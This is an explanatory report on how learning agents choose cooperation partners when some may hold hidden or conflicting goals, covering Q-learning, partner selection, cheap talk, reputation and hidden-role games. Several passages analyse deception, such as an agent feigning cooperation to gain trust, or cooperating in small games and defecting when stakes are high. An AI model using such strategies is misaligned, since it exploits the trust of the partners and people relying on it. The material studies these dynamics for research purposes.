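# How learning agents decide whom to cooperate with when others may have hidden goals

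## The problem of choosing partners whose goals are hidden

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn at once, each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. Agents often gain by working together, but they cannot directly observe each other's goals. A chess player faces a simple version of this problem when choosing between moves suggested by two advisors, one who wants the player to win and one who wants the player to lose. Both may suggest sound moves early in the game, because a saboteur who proposes an obvious blunder loses all influence before the position becomes critical. Sound early suggestions are therefore weaker evidence of good intent than they seem. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats a chess experiment of this design as one case of a wider problem, which also includes computer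 networks where an attacker controls some of the machines.

In this report, an agent is misaligned when its goal conflicts with the goals of the agents it deals with. In most experiments on this problem, researchers assign the conflicting goal through rewards or instructions rather than studying one that arose in training. These experiments can show whether agents detect and handle a misaligned partner, but they give little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce one.

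### Learning from reward, alone and in company

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on under its policy, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81. The agent learns by trying actions and shifting its policy towards those that raised the total, without being told which action was correct.

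Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in state s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep learning about the alternatives.

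The method is guaranteed to converge for a single learner, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out exactly when that guarantee holds in a group. If every other agent keeps to a fixed policy, the learner can treat their behavior as part of the environment's randomness and faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the others are also learning, the reward for the same action in the same state can change as their policies change. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the learner's estimates describe how its partners used to behave. For this reason, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, had their agents discard stored experience after every episode and train only on the latest.

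Many systems learn by self-play, in which agents practise against copies of themselves or against others trained alongside them. This supplies as many partners as needed, but the agents can settle into conventions that outsiders do not share. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents who score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One training run may settle on always sending 0 and another on always sending 1. Agents from the same run score perfectly together, but a pair with one agent from each run scores nothing, even though neither agent is hostile. An agent trained only by self-play could easily mistake an unfamiliar partner for a hostile one.

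Language models start with a different kind of training, in which they learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Reinforcement fine-tuning then rewards some of a model's outputs, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard two-player example. Anastassacos and colleagues used the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is the row player's.

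| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent did last time. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, which is one point more for any q. A learner that tries both actions will find this out, and so will its partner. As both cooperate less, their average payoffs fall from 3 towards 1, but defecting still earns one point more than cooperating. An agent's defections also teach its partner to defect, but the current round's reward doesn't include the resulting loss. Anastassacos and colleagues found that two Q-learners playing this game learned to defect every time, and that agents in a larger population paired at random did the same. Cooperation emerged only when the agents could choose their partners.

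The drift is common but not inevitable. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps the outcomes for two Q-learners across values of α and γ, and finds regions of high and low cooperation and one region of full defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found another exception among learners who are selfish and short-sighted throughout. Each of their 2,500 simulated agents had two adjustable traits, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated (reciprocity) and its chance of cooperating after the other player defected (forgiveness). At every step, each agent changed both traits in the direction that most improved its average payoff against the whole population. Cooperating reduced an agent's own payoff by c and raised the other player's by b. Cooperating more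 therefore benefits an agent only if the other player responds strongly enough, meaning that the other player's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than c/b, which was one half in the main simulations. When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied, slow learners still had high reciprocity after forgiveness had collapsed everywhere, and the population went on to a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The one-point argument above does not cover this case because it assumes a partner who does not react.

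### Hidden-role games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone can see the conflict in the payoff table, but in a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, most players don't know who is in conflict with whom. An uninformed majority must find a minority that knows everyone's role and works against the majority. In Mafia, for instance, the mafiosi secretly choose a villager to eliminate each night, and all the survivors vote each day on whom to remove. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) describes one team as having the advantage in numbers and the other in information. Its game has five players, one of whom is an impostor, and assigns roles and colours at random so that a player's appearance doesn't reveal their role. A loyal player starts with four equally likely suspects. Its belief is the probability it assigns to each possible arrangement of roles,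 which it updates as it watches the others behave.

Carminati and colleagues give the general form of this problem. Players are split at random into two teams at the start. Members of a team share one payoff, and whatever one team gains the other loses. Only the minority learns who is on which team. The majority wants to pass information to its own members and keep it from the minority, but cannot tell them apart.

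The formal solution assumes that the minority knows the majority's strategy in advance and picks the best reply, which often means acting as a loyal player would. The reverse assumption would make the game trivial, because loyal players could agree on a password that a minority already committed to its strategy did not know, say it in the first round, and end the game there. Carminati and colleagues find that a computer can sometimes work out the majority's best play efficiently. Their result requires a small fixed number of players, private channels, a minority of strictly less than half, and a single controller directing the whole minority. In the solution, the players run a cryptographic protocol that replaces a trusted mediator, which is very different from how people argue around a table.

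However, a saboteur that always imitated a loyal player would do no damage. It has to act differently at some point to reach its goal, and the majority's evidence comes mostly from those differences.

### Cheap talk

The obvious way to learn what a partner wants is to ask. Economists call such exchanges cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring example to show when it works. A firm wants to give a demanding job to an able worker and an easier job to a less able one, but only the worker, Sally, knows her ability. If each type of worker is happier in the job that suits her, Sally has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that both types want it, a less able Sally would also claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

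Would-be partners are in the same position as Sally in the second version, since loyal agents and saboteurs both want others to think they are loyal. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a case where every type of sender prefers the receiver to cooperate, and proves that free messages then carry no information in any stationary equilibrium, a condition known as babbling. Adding an arbitrarily small cost that differs between good and bad types is enough to make messages partly informative.

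In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one party can tell another when their goals lie between full agreement and full conflict. In the version Garrido-Merchán presents, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and a receiver must guess it, but the sender wants the guess to be too high by an amount b, the bias. The sender can then convey only which of N intervals contains the number, where N is the largest whole number satisfying 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 allows only one, which gives the receiver no information. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a wider communication channel does not help learning agents if their rewards diverge.

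These results apply to equilibrium play when messages are considered on their own. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several things that can restore credibility, including a reliable record of behaviour, longer conversations and repeated dealings, and notes that people tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In a hidden-role game, players may also be able to check a message against what they saw, for example when someone claims to have been in one room but was seen in another.

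### Estimating, relying and changing incentives

An agent that doesn't know its partner's goals must estimate them and decide whether to rely on the estimate. It may also be able to change what the partner stands to gain.

From here on, trust means the agent's estimate of how likely the other is to act cooperatively, though usage in the literature varies. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) observes that earlier game-theoretic work mostly equated trust with high levels of cooperation, and proposes defining it as reduced monitoring of the other agent. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) adopt that definition in *Trust or Check?* because they see trust as an influence on cooperation but distinct from it. Reduced monitoring has the advantage that an outsider can observe it, but the decision to monitor less depends on the stakes and the resources needed to check as well as on the agent's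 estimate.

Whether an agent should cooperate depends on the stakes as well as on how likely its partner is to be aligned. Suppose cooperation is worth +2 with an aligned partner and −6 with a misaligned one, and declining is worth 0. If the partner is aligned with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p − 6(1 − p), or 8p − 6, on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. An agent that puts the probability at 0.7 should therefore decline, even though it thinks its partner is probably aligned. If the possible loss grew from 6 to 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.83, and an agent that puts the probability at 0.8 would have to switch from cooperating to declining without having learned anything new about its partner.

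We can use the same numbers to calculate the value of testing a partner before cooperating. At p = 0.6, cooperating with an untested partner is too risky, so the agent declines and gets 0. A perfect test would let it cooperate in the 60% of cases where the partner is aligned, for an average of 1.2, so a test is worth up to 1.2. At p = 0.9, the agent would cooperate without a test and average 1.2. A perfect test would raise that to 1.8 by removing the bad cases, so a test is worth at most 0.6. The value is highest, up to 1.5, at the threshold between declining and cooperating.

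An agent can lose by checking its partners too much. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), teams of language-model agents could spend resources to verify their teammates' work. The agent that formed trust fastest won every scenario involving adversity. The agent that never came to trust anyone lost all of them, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

Real tests are imperfect, and deceivers try to make them less reliable. Deception is behaviour that gives another agent a false belief to the deceiver's advantage. The definition requires no conscious intent, so it can apply to a policy shaped by training. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) raises the possibility that a malevolent agent could feign cooperation until a learning partner trusts it, then do more harm by exploiting that trust. Suppose aligned partners always pass a test, and a fraction f of misaligned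 partners also pass. For the agent at p = 0.6, the test is then worth 1.2 − 2.4f. When f reaches 0.5, the test is worth nothing to this agent, because cooperating with a partner who passes only breaks even on average. The agent at p = 0.9 still gains 0.3 from the same test, because it can avoid the partners who fail. A test that worked well when the agents were first trained may stop working if misaligned partners keep learning.

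Changing the partner's incentives avoids some of this difficulty, because even a selfish partner has reason to cooperate if it gains by doing so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of more than one point for each defection makes cooperation the better choice for any selfish player. Bashir and colleagues studied a related case in which AI developers save money by releasing unsafe systems and users can check on them at a cost. Safe and widely used systems prevailed only when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still afford to check at least occasionally.

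Agents can also reward one another directly, which raised cooperation in experiments that Chelărescu reviews. But a deceiver could reward the others for staying away from a shared resource and then keep most of it. Fines and rewards both depend on the partner having something to gain from a deal. In a hidden-role game, one team's gain is the other's loss, so no transfer of rewards within the game could leave both sides better off. The majority can only limit the damage, usually by voting the suspect out.

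## Selfish learners that choose their partners

A fine can make defection unprofitable, but someone has to set and collect it. Letting agents choose their partners can have a similar effect without a central authority, because an agent that defects may find that nobody picks it for the next game. In a 2020 paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether this pressure is enough to make purely selfish Q-learners cooperate.

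Each round of their game has two stages. First, every agent sees the last move each of the others made, regardless of whom it was against, and picks one of them as a partner. The chosen agent can't refuse, and several agents may pick the same one. Each pair then plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when they meet). An agent therefore plays at least once per round, with the partner it picked, and once more for every agent that picked it.

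### One model for choosing and one for playing

Each agent runs two Q-learning models. In the selection model, the state is the list of everyone else's last moves and the possible actions are the other agents. In the playing model, the state is the current partner's last move and the possible actions are to cooperate or defect. Both models use the update rule described earlier. If an agent defects against a partner whose last move was cooperative, and the partner cooperates again, the update is

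Q(c, D) ← Q(c, D) + α [ 4 + 0.99 max Q(s′, a′) − Q(c, D) ]

Here c means that the partner cooperated last time, D means that the agent defects, and 0.99 is the discount factor. If the agent's estimates of Q(c, D) and of the best action's value in the next state are both 200, the bracket equals 4 + 198 − 200 = 2. With α at 0.1, Q(c, D) rises to 200.2.

Picking a partner earns no payoff, so the selection model learns from the payoffs of the games that follow and comes to favour partners who have led to high payoffs. In a population of 20, the list of last moves can take more than half a million forms, too many to store a separate estimate for each. Each model is therefore a small neural network that generalises from past lists. Agents pick a random partner 10% of the time and make a random move 5% of the time.

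Because the two models are separate, an agent may pick the partner it considers most likely to cooperate and then defect against that partner.

### Why agents could learn only four strategies

The playing model's only input is whether its partner last cooperated or defected. It can respond to each in two ways, so there are four strategies.

| Strategy | If the partner last cooperated | If the partner last defected |
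|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reverse Tit-for-Tat | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-Tat usually means repaying a partner for what it did to you. In this experiment it also means defecting against a stranger who last defected against someone else. Anastassacos and colleagues showed only one past move to keep the strategies easy to interpret. Two past moves would have allowed 16 strategies, and three would have allowed 256.

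### From defection to Tit-for-Tat

Since defecting always earns one point more in the current game, an agent can gain from cooperating only through later games. Suppose a cooperative record brings an agent m additional games in the next round. If the agents who pick it also cooperate, it earns 3 points in each of those games. Cooperating then earns more overall when 3m is greater than 1, so the agent needs roughly one additional game every three rounds. But if the agents who pick it defect, an agent that keeps cooperating earns nothing from the additional games.

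This calculation helps explain the four phases that Anastassacos and colleagues observed over 14 runs. Until about episode 2,500, the agents had not yet learned to pick partners well. A cooperative record brought few extra games, and almost every agent learned to defect.

The second phase lasted until about episode 5,000. Agents had become better at finding partners who had just cooperated, but mostly defected against them. Mutual defection fell steeply and exploitation rose. In a sample episode from the start of this phase, cooperators were chosen far more often than other agents but earned about the same, as the calculation predicts for agents chosen only by exploiters.

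In the third phase, agents learned to defect against partners who had defected last time. A habitual defector that picked a partner with a cooperative record was increasingly likely to meet a Tit-for-Tat player and get 1 point instead of 4. Exploitation fell, and mutual cooperation rose steadily from about episode 7,500, becoming the most common outcome by about episode 10,000. By then, 90% of the partners agents picked had cooperated in their previous game.

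After about episode 15,000, the population mostly settled. A large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, most agents played Tit-for-Tat, and total reward was at its highest. The randomly paired agents in the control condition kept defecting.

### The cost of punishing a defector

Tit-for-Tat kept the population cooperating, but it did not earn the most points. Suppose a Tit-for-Tat player, Ann, meets a habitual defector and defects in return. She gets 1 point instead of 0, but everyone can now see that her last move was a defection, so fewer agents pick her in the next round. If she then picks another Tit-for-Tat player, Ben, he sees her defection and defects, while she cooperates because his record is good. Ann gets 0 points and regains her good record, but Ben now has a bad one. Agents can see that another agent defected but not why, so one justified punishment can set off another.

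An agent that always cooperates loses a point whenever it meets a defector, but its record shows no defections, so others keep picking it. Once Tit-for-Tat players had made defection unprofitable, unconditional cooperators earned the most. They relied on this protection while other agents bore the burden of providing it, which economists call second-order free riding. If every agent had switched to always cooperating, a single defector could have collected 4 points from each of them.

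One remedy is to let agents punish without defecting. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) studied learning populations in which an agent could give up some of its own reward to reduce another's. Direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own partner, promoted cooperation, especially when combined with partner selection and reputation. Punishment by third parties produced more cooperation still, but populations that used only direct punishment earned more reward overall, since every punishment lowers the rewards of both agents involved. Dasgupta and Musolesi also warn that competition for partners can encourage agents to punish cooperators, because damaging a rival's standing makes the punisher look better by comparison.

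Another remedy is a record that accounts for why an agent defected. Under a norm called stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with agents who have good reputations and defecting against those who have bad ones, so Ann would have kept her good name. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) imposed this norm on ten Q-learners, paired at random, with one reputation in a thousand assigned wrongly. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful neighbours, predict about 70% cooperation when a cooperator's partner gains five times what the cooperator gives up. The Q-learners mostly defected at that ratio, and even at a ratio of ten they reached only about 40% cooperation.

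A good reputation helps an agent only if others act on it, and these agents learned to defect before any of them had learned to use reputations. Cooperation became reliable at the lower ratio once the researchers gave 20% of the population a fixed rule of cooperating only with agents in good standing. So an informative record was not enough when partners met at random. In the earlier experiment, partner choice gave agents a reason to use the record from the start, even if only to find someone to exploit.

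### Too little exploration and too much

The shift from exploitation to cooperation also depended on how often agents made random moves. Early on, a lone cooperator among defectors benefits from its partners' random moves, because a partner's accidental cooperation gives it 3 points and some evidence that cooperating can be rewarded. Later, when most agents cooperate, an accidental defection deprives the partner of 3 points and damages the defecting agent's record.

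Anastassacos and colleagues found that with more exploration, the population passed through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. With too little exploration, it failed to reach cooperation even when they doubled the number of episodes.

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, a later paper by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 30 agents, and a further reason for it. When agents chose randomly 1% of the time, mutual cooperation began to rise sharply around episode 12,500 and eventually exceeded 90%. Halving this rate delayed the rise to episode 25,000. Raising it to 5% sped up learning but kept mutual cooperation below 80%, because more agents settled on unconditional cooperation and the population was less able to resist defectors.

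### How a deceiver could use a one-step record

Every agent in the 2020 experiment cooperated for selfish reasons, so a clean record was evidence of how an agent behaved under those incentives, not of concern for its partners. The record was always accurate and visible to everyone, so a deceiver could not forge it, but it could clear a bad record with one cooperative move.

Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that an antisocial agent could cooperate occasionally to win a partner and then exploit it, a possibility that Anastassacos and colleagues did not explore. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents could not have learned this plan, because it requires an agent to cooperate when its own record is bad and defect when its record is clean, and the playing model was given only the partner's record. A habitual defector did cooperate in about one game in 40, when a random move happened to be cooperative,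 and it then looked trustworthy until its next game.

The payoffs give a rough idea of how well a deliberate deceiver would have done by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Against Tit-for-Tat players, it earns 4 when it defects with a clean record. Its next partner sees the defection and defects, so the deceiver earns 0 when it cooperates to restore its record. It averages 2 points per game, compared with 3 for an agent that always cooperates with the same partners. Against unconditional cooperators, it earns 4 when it defects and 3 when it cooperates, an average of 3.5. If a fraction x of its partners cooperate unconditionally and the rest play Tit-for-Tat, it averages (4 + 3x)/2, which is greater than 3 only when x is above two-thirds. Most agents in the final population played Tit-for-Tat, so alternating would have been a poor way to earn points, even before counting how much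 less often the deceiver would have been chosen after each defection.

That protection depends on every game having the same stakes. Suppose one game in a long series is worth ten times as much as the others. Defecting in that game earns 40 points instead of 30, and the deceiver then loses 3 points restoring its record, so it gains 7 overall by cooperating in the small games and defecting in the large one. A misaligned agent that wants to harm its partners, and does not mind earning less itself, could defect at ordinary stakes too. Partner choice in this experiment reduced the number of games a known defector played, but the defector could always find someone to play against because a chosen partner cannot refuse.

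A longer record would make alternating less rewarding. If agents could see each other's last five moves and avoided anyone who had defected in any of them, a deceiver would need five cooperative games to recover instead of one. Ann would also need five after punishing a defector, so a longer record would discourage punishment as well as deception unless it distinguished justified defections from others. It also wouldn't expose an agent that cooperates in every small game while it waits for a large one.

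Ren and Zeng's later *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives agents more history. Agents in a network learn from long-term experience which neighbours to interact with, and cooperation increases. This supports using longer memory against agents that defect regularly. A test of deception would need agents that can see their own standing and plan around it.

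### Records with gaps

Few agents outside a simulation can see what every potential partner did last. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) call it restrictive to assume that agents can see this or that they can pick any partner without its consent. They obtained cooperation from agents that could only leave a partner and take a random replacement.

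Leung and colleagues still let agents choose their partners freely but removed the public record. Each agent remembered only the last move that each of the others had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% when only the agent that picked the partner updated its selection model after a game. It rose above 40% when the chosen agent updated its model too, but exploitation remained the most common outcome. Agents kept returning to the few partners they knew, picking an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, so they had little information about anyone else when a familiar partner changed its strategy.

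The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. This brought mutual cooperation above 90% in a population of 30, and agents picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode. With 50 agents, cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. In another test, agents used either the full public record or only their own experience, and using the record with a probability of 0.3 was enough for about 85% cooperation. So the public record in the original experiment contained far more information than the agents needed.

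These gaps are easier to cope with than lies. An observer's memory may be out of date, but it always holds a move that the agent made. A deceiver also can't lie to observers or choose who watches. If it could cooperate in front of observers and defect in private, their memories would help it find victims.

Agents learn to be wary when they have no record of a new partner. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studied 20 agents that met as strangers and could tell a first meeting from a later one. Most learned to defect in the first game, stay with the partner anyway, and cooperate in later games, either unconditionally or through Tit-for-Tat. Game theorists call the opening stretch of defection a hazing period. Because each new partner begins by defecting, it is unprofitable to exploit one partner and then move on to another, but well-meaning newcomers face the same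 initial defection as deceivers.

### When the others want different things

In a population of selfish agents, every agent prefers a cooperative partner, so cooperating makes an agent more likely to be chosen. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested what happens when some agents don't share that preference. They kept the payoffs, network size and exploration rates of the 2020 experiment but gave the agents different goals. Besides selfish agents, there were four prosocial and four antisocial types, whose goals included maximising or minimising the two players' total payoff and making their payoffs equal or unequal. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the others.

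Selfish agents mostly defected in these populations, even when they made up half of the group and had 30,000 episodes to learn, twice as long as the all-selfish population had needed to settle. In most cases they ended up cooperating only slightly more often than chance, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to pressure to get picked. When selfish agents formed the majority, most other types still picked them about as often as anyone else. The few types that avoided them included agents rewarded for defecting against cooperators, which needed cooperative partners to earn that reward. Selfish agents cooperated most, about 40% of the time, in the population where most agents were rewarded for equal payoffs.

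Agents that followed a moral rule lost 5 points for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperative, and no other outcome affected their reward. They learned to cooperate almost all the time. They also learned to use the public record, which was always accurate, to choose known defectors as partners, because defecting against a defector carried no penalty. When these agents formed the majority, about 60% of moves in the population were cooperative, compared with about 70% when most agents maximised the total payoff or were rewarded for cooperating. The defectors they chose repeatedly exploited them and earned especially high payoffs.

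## When leaving a bad partner is enough to make cooperation pay

The agents in the 2020 experiment could see everyone's last move and choose any partner they liked. An agent with less freedom might be able to leave a partner but not choose the next one. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) works out mathematically when leaving is enough to make selfish learners cooperate. That depends largely on how much the other agents differ from one another.

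### Four rules for keeping or leaving a partner

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent receives b points whenever its partner cooperates and c points whenever it itself defects, so defecting always earns c more in the current round. Setting b = 3 and c = 1 gives the payoffs of the 2020 experiment.

In each episode, one learning agent plays a fixed number of rounds, starting with a random partner from a large population. After every round a rule determines whether the pair stays together. If it splits, the agent gets another random partner. Russell and colleagues compared four rules:

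- Out-for-Tat: the pair stays together only if both cooperated.
- Reverse Out-for-Tat: the pair stays together only if both defected.
- Always stay: the pair stays together whatever happened.
- Always switch: the pair splits whatever happened.

A single number describes each agent's behaviour. This number, x, is the probability that the agent cooperates in any round, regardless of what its partner did or how many rounds are left.

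### Learning by policy gradient

Unlike Q-learning, policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Each agent here keeps one score for cooperating and one for defecting, and the softmax formula converts them into x. After an episode, the agent shifts its scores towards the action it took in each round, in proportion to the points it collected from that round to the end of the episode. Actions that tend to come before high totals therefore become more likely.

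Averaged over many episodes, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2α x²(1 − x)² ΔG

where α is the learning rate. To find ΔG, take any one round and compare the points the agent can expect from then on if it cooperates in that round with the points it can expect if it defects. ΔG is the sum of these differences over all the rounds. The other factors are never negative, so cooperation rises when ΔG is positive and falls when it is negative. Agents that almost always or almost never cooperate change slowly, because x²(1 − x)² is then close to zero.

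### How a rule changes whom an agent meets next

Consider a two-round episode under Out-for-Tat. Let m be the average of the cooperation rates in the population and V their variance, the average squared distance from m.

If the agent cooperates in the first round, a partner with cooperation rate y also cooperates with probability y, in which case the pair stays together and the agent faces the same rate y again. Otherwise the agent gets a new partner, whose rate is m on average. The expected rate in the second round is therefore y² + (1 − y)m. Across all possible partners, y² averages m² + V, so the whole expression averages m + V. If the agent defects in the first round, the pair always splits and the expected rate is m.

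So cooperating raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by V, which is worth bV points. It costs c points in the first round. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing, because the episode is over. Adding these up gives

ΔG = (bV − c) − c = bV − 2c

The reverse rule gives the same result by punishing defection with worse partners, whereas Out-for-Tat rewards cooperation with better ones. Under the reverse rule, cooperating ends the partnership, so the next partner's expected rate is m. Defecting keeps the partner with probability 1 − y, so the agent mostly keeps defectors and the expected rate falls to m − V.

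Under the other two rules, an agent's move has no effect on whom it meets, and ΔG is −2c. Russell and colleagues prove that average learning then leads the population to full defection from any starting mix. For "always stay", this result depends on partners never reacting to how an agent treats them, but the language models in the next section do react.

Suppose b = 10 and c = 1, and half the population cooperates at a rate of 0.05 and the other half at 0.95. The average rate is 0.5 and every agent is 0.45 away from it, so V = 0.45² = 0.2025.

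| Rule | Next partner's expected rate if the agent cooperates | If the agent defects | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | 0.7025 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | 0.5 | 0.2975 | +0.025 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Always switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

### How different the others must be

If the cooperation rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is only 1/12. ΔG under Out-for-Tat then drops to about −1.17, and cooperation falls.

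Variety matters because a partner's move is useful evidence only if partners differ. If everyone cooperated half the time, a partner who had just cooperated would be no more likely than a stranger to cooperate in the next round, so an agent would gain nothing by keeping that partner.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. ΔG can therefore be positive in two rounds only if b/4 > 2c, or b > 8c. The main text of the paper gives the requirement as b > 4c, but this does not follow from the paper's formula, which the appendix repeats in the proof of the main theorem. With b = 3 and c = 1, ΔG is at most 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so two rounds are never enough.

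### Longer episodes

More rounds give a good partnership more time to pay off. Russell and colleagues prove that every round except the last adds at least bV − c to ΔG under Out-for-Tat or its reverse, so over H rounds

ΔG ≥ (H − 1)(bV − c) − c

In the divided population with b = 10, ΔG is at least 3.1 with five rounds, compared with 0.025 with two. In very long episodes, this lower bound is positive when bV is clearly above c. At maximum variance that means b > 4c, so the paper's figure fits long episodes but not the two-round case.

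With b = 3 and c = 1, the lower bound is negative at every length, because bV is at most 0.75. But the bound includes only the benefit in the next round, and an agent may keep a good partner for longer. For example, suppose half the others in a population always cooperate and half never do. Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that almost always cooperates keeps a cooperator once it has found one. Its chance of having one is 1/2 in the first round, then 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16 in the next three.

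If this agent defects in the first round, it must search again, and its chances in the remaining rounds become 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Its chances fall by a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, a loss worth about 1.31 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 1.69 points for defecting in the second round, 1.31 in the third and none in the fourth. The losses total 4.31 points, slightly more than the 4 points that four defections would earn, so ΔG is about +0.31 and the agent learns to cooperate even more.

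An agent that rarely cooperates doesn't get this benefit, because even if it finds a good partner, it soon loses that partner by defecting. However long the episode lasts, a single cooperative move earns it only about 0.75 points and loses it 1. At these payoffs, the same population can therefore lead frequent cooperators to cooperate more and habitual defectors to cooperate less.

### Why average learning stops short, and what randomness adds

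As agents approach full cooperation they become more alike, so V falls. In the two-round case, learning stops when bV falls to 2c, and Russell and colleagues prove that the average dynamics never reach full cooperation. Learning can stop very early. In the divided population with b = 10, it stops once V has fallen from 0.2025 to 0.2. Solving the learning equation for the two groups shows that the low group rises from 0.05 to about 0.065 and the high group from 0.95 to about 0.96, which raises average cooperation from 0.50 to 0.51.

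Individual agents don't follow the average exactly, because each update depends on the partners and moves in one episode. Two agents with the same policy can therefore drift apart. Russell and colleagues added this randomness to their equation as a random walk and compared the result with simulations of 1,000 agents playing two-round episodes, with b = 3 and c = 0.1.

In one set of simulations, cooperation rates started with a variance of 0.05. This was below the two-round formula's minimum of 2c/b, or about 0.067, so average learning would at first have reduced cooperation. Even so, under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a group that cooperated and a group that defected. Under the other two rules, defection took over.

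In another set of simulations, every agent started at exactly 0.5. Under Out-for-Tat, a group of cooperators emerged when the learning rate was 0.01 but not when it was 0.001, even though the researchers ran the slower learners for ten times as long. With larger updates, chance changes each agent's policy more, so the population spreads out faster. This may explain why earlier simulations reached cooperation from identical starting policies. A higher learning rate does not guarantee cooperation, because the equation allows more than one long-run outcome and the starting population affects which one occurs. The equation also becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises.

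### Agents that learn when to leave

Russell and colleagues imposed the rule for leaving, but selfish agents can also learn one themselves. Leung and Turrini studied 20 Q-learners that played 20 rounds per episode. The payoffs were like those of the 2020 experiment, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points instead of 4. Before each round, both partners decided whether to stay or leave. If either left, both went into a pool for random re-pairing. Agents saw only their current partner's last move, which a new partner had made against someone else.

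During the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. Over the next 2,500, more learned to stay with any partner or to follow Out-for-Tat, but most still defected. Once these two rules were common, agents began to learn Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation, and by about episode 20,000 mutual cooperation was overtaking mutual defection. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and about 85% did by the end of runs twice as long. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation grew faster and also ended above 80%.

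According to Leung and Turrini, agents learned in this order because an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector but can be hurt by punishing one. As more agents left defectors, cooperators found each other and stayed together, which made cooperating worth learning. Late in training, the remaining habitual defectors made most of the decisions to leave.

Leaving is attractive only if the next partner is likely to be better. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, studied this in a network of 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut a link, but decided whether to cooperate by copying neighbours, favouring those who earned more. More than 90% learned Out-for-Tat early on. Where defection spread anyway, some went back to staying with everyone, since a replacement would probably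 defect too. Cooperation took over only when agents could change neighbours quickly relative to how often they copied them. Defectors earn the most at first, so fast copying spreads defection before cooperators can leave them.

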